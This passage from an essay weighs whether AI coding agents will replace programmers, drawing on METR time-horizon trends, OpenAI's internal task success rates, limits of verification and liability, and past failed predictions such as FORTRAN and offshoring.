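Clark (2026), an Anthropic co-founder, traces the horizon's rise in his newsletter *Import AI 455*, from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year. If that growth continued, models would reach 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in November 2027, and more than a working year in November 2028.

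However, increasing the time horizon by the same multiple is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise between 2023 and 2024 was in this easier range, so it exaggerated the progress of those years. The rise since then has been more impressive, because difficulty increases steadily with length beyond 30 minutes.

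### From test tasks to real work

A model with a time horizon of 27 hours fails at half of the tasks of that length, and few employers would keep a programmer who failed that often. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter than at 50%. If this ratio still holds, the model's horizon at 80% success is 5.4 hours. The same curve gives about two hours at 90% success and eight minutes at 99%. The 99% figure extrapolates further than the data can support, but it illustrates how sharply the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

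A high failure rate matters less if an automatic test can pick out the attempts that worked. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Without such a test, errors accumulate. If a project consists of ten tasks that each depend on the one before, and nobody corrects mistakes, an agent with a 50% success rate on each task completes the whole project about once in a thousand attempts.

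Unlike much of a programmer's work, METR's tasks come with automatic scoring. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin notes that the tasks also involve no other agents and that few of them penalize mistakes, both of which METR acknowledges. An agent can try again after deleting a table of test data, but it may not be able to after deleting a bank's customer records. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) adds that tasks in a real job are linked, that their goals shift, and that people disagree about whether they have been done well.

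An agent that can't finish a well-defined task certainly can't do the whole job, so the rising horizon has removed one obstacle, even if others remain. Witkin therefore goes too far in concluding that we learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace workers.

OpenAI's figures from its own research staff are closer to real work. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training and reporting on it, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models, which is a demanding kind of programming.

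These rates are far below what a 27-hour horizon seems to imply. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR measures a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer takes, and that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. This explains part of the gap, because a 27-hour task could then take the expert less than three hours, which is about the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed half the time.

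The gap is wider at higher reliability. Naam calculates that agents complete 80% of real tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give figures 41 and 33 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than these extrapolations predict. The real-world data are a better guide to programmers' jobs than the benchmark, but they come from two AI companies whose researchers may give agents unusually difficult work. OpenAI's figure also includes Naam's own adjustment for unclear or impossible requests.

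### Can AI decide what to do?

Programmers also choose an approach and notice when it isn't working. AI research is a demanding test of both skills. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents tried to answer the central questions of unpublished research papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work.

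Most programmers would fail this test too, since few of them have done original AI research. The case studies are therefore weak evidence about whether AI could replace someone who maintains an insurer's website.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents at OpenAI still struggle with research judgement, planning experiments and the quality of their software. Software quality also matters in more ordinary work, such as the insurer's, which doesn't require experiments.

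AI models' judgement is improving, though. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests for AI systems. It rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier, although its staff considered none of the designs useful.

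AI may also speed up its own improvement, in which case weaknesses in present models would not last as long. Naam reports that METR estimates an internal measure of Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR thinks AI-assisted research probably caused most of the acceleration. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these findings properly. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

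### Would anyone still need a programmer?

At an Nvidia conference in Mumbai, Huang said that "as we speak, AI has no possibility of doing what we do", NDTV Profit reports. The phrase "as we speak" matters because a weakness of today's models protects programmers only until better models arrive. People who expect programmers to remain necessary usually give reasons they think will hold for longer.

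Part of a programmer's job is to find out what customers want, because they often can't say exactly. A clinic manager who asks for a simpler booking page may want fewer clicks for patients or fewer phone calls for staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He had thought AI was past this problem, so it may be a fault of this model more than a limit of AI.

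An agent can also ask questions, or build three versions of the page and let the manager choose. With better models, someone will still have to settle conflicts, such as when patients want evening appointments and the staff want to go home, but the manager can do that without being a programmer.

**Knowledge of the organisation.** An insurer's payment program may round certain sums in a strange way because of a court settlement fifteen years ago. If only one programmer remembers why, an agent that tidies up the code could cost the company a lot of money. This protects that programmer's job for now. But agents can search old emails and contracts faster than a new employee can, and they can ask the people who remember. The company also has good reason to write such knowledge down before the programmer retires. How much this limits agents depends mostly on what they can access and how well they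 remember it.

**Verification.** Someone has to check that a program works. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Clark points out that engineers increasingly have AI write the tests and check the code too, so checking isn't safe from automation just because it comes after coding.

AI checks are particularly weak when the agent has misunderstood the request. If a shop promises refunds within 30 days, the owner may mean 30 days from delivery, while the agent counts from the order. The agent writes both the program and the test on that assumption, so the test passes. A second AI system might catch the mistake, but only if it has better information about what the owner meant. People will therefore still have to confirm what they want, however good AI becomes. The shop owner can do this by reading a plain description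 of the refund rule, without knowing how to code. Finding security flaws and technical errors does take expertise, but better models could supply it.

When software injures a patient or loses a customer's savings, the victims and the courts want to hold a person or a company responsible. This may be the most durable argument against AI taking over the whole job, because it depends more on laws and trust than on what AI can do. However, the company that sells the software usually bears the liability, and it could accept that risk without employing many programmers.

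Regulators could go further and require a qualified engineer to approve every change to medical or aircraft software. That would protect some jobs, but not necessarily today's number. If people still had to do a twentieth of the old work, the number of jobs would stay the same only if customers bought twenty times as much software.

People will probably stay involved in software, at least in deciding what it should do and answering for the consequences. Customers, managers and lawyers would do much of this work. The reasons for keeping programmers in particular, such as their skill at finding technical errors and their memory of old systems, are the ones that better AI is most likely to weaken.

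### Earlier predictions that programmers would disappear

Since the 1950s, people have expected technology to make programmers unnecessary. IBM's 1954 preliminary report on FORTRAN, an early language that a compiler translates into machine code, said that FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". In a sense it did, since programmers no longer had to write out every machine instruction. COBOL followed around 1960. Its commands resembled English, partly so that managers could read programs. Some people hoped that managers would write them too, but companies hired COBOL programmers instead.

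James Martin, a British computer consultant, argued in *Application Development Without Programmers* (1981) that computers were spreading too fast for there ever to be enough programmers, so users would have to make their own programs with simpler tools. Many did, mostly with spreadsheets and databases, but the profession kept growing. In *Decline and Fall of the American Programmer* (1992), the software engineer Edward Yourdon predicted that cheaper competitors abroad would take over the work by the end of the decade. Four years later he withdrew the prediction in *Rise and Resurrection of the American Programmer*.

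Yourdon was more right than he later thought. The United States had roughly half a million workers classified as computer programmers around 2000, more than five times as many as in May 2025. Even allowing for changed job titles, jobs writing code to others' specifications declined, but growth in software development hid that decline in the total.

These failures are a good reason to distrust precise dates and to ask whether a forecast is about code or about people, but they are much weaker evidence that programmers are safe from AI. Compilers needed exact instructions, so someone still had to turn a manager's wish into a complete and consistent program. Martin's tools likewise left users to work out the logic. Offshoring moved the work to other programmers, so we can't infer from it what happens when the work needs no programmer. A coding agent, by contrast, starts from the manager's vague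 wish, fills in what is missing and tests the result.

The record is also one-sided, because it comes from an occupation that survived. People who calculated by hand could have pointed to a long series of calculating machines that had failed to replace them, until electronic computers did. Those earlier machines, like compilers, sped up one part of the job and never became able to do the rest. Coding agents are improving at several parts at once, including some that earlier tools left entirely to people, such as designing tests and choosing what to try next.
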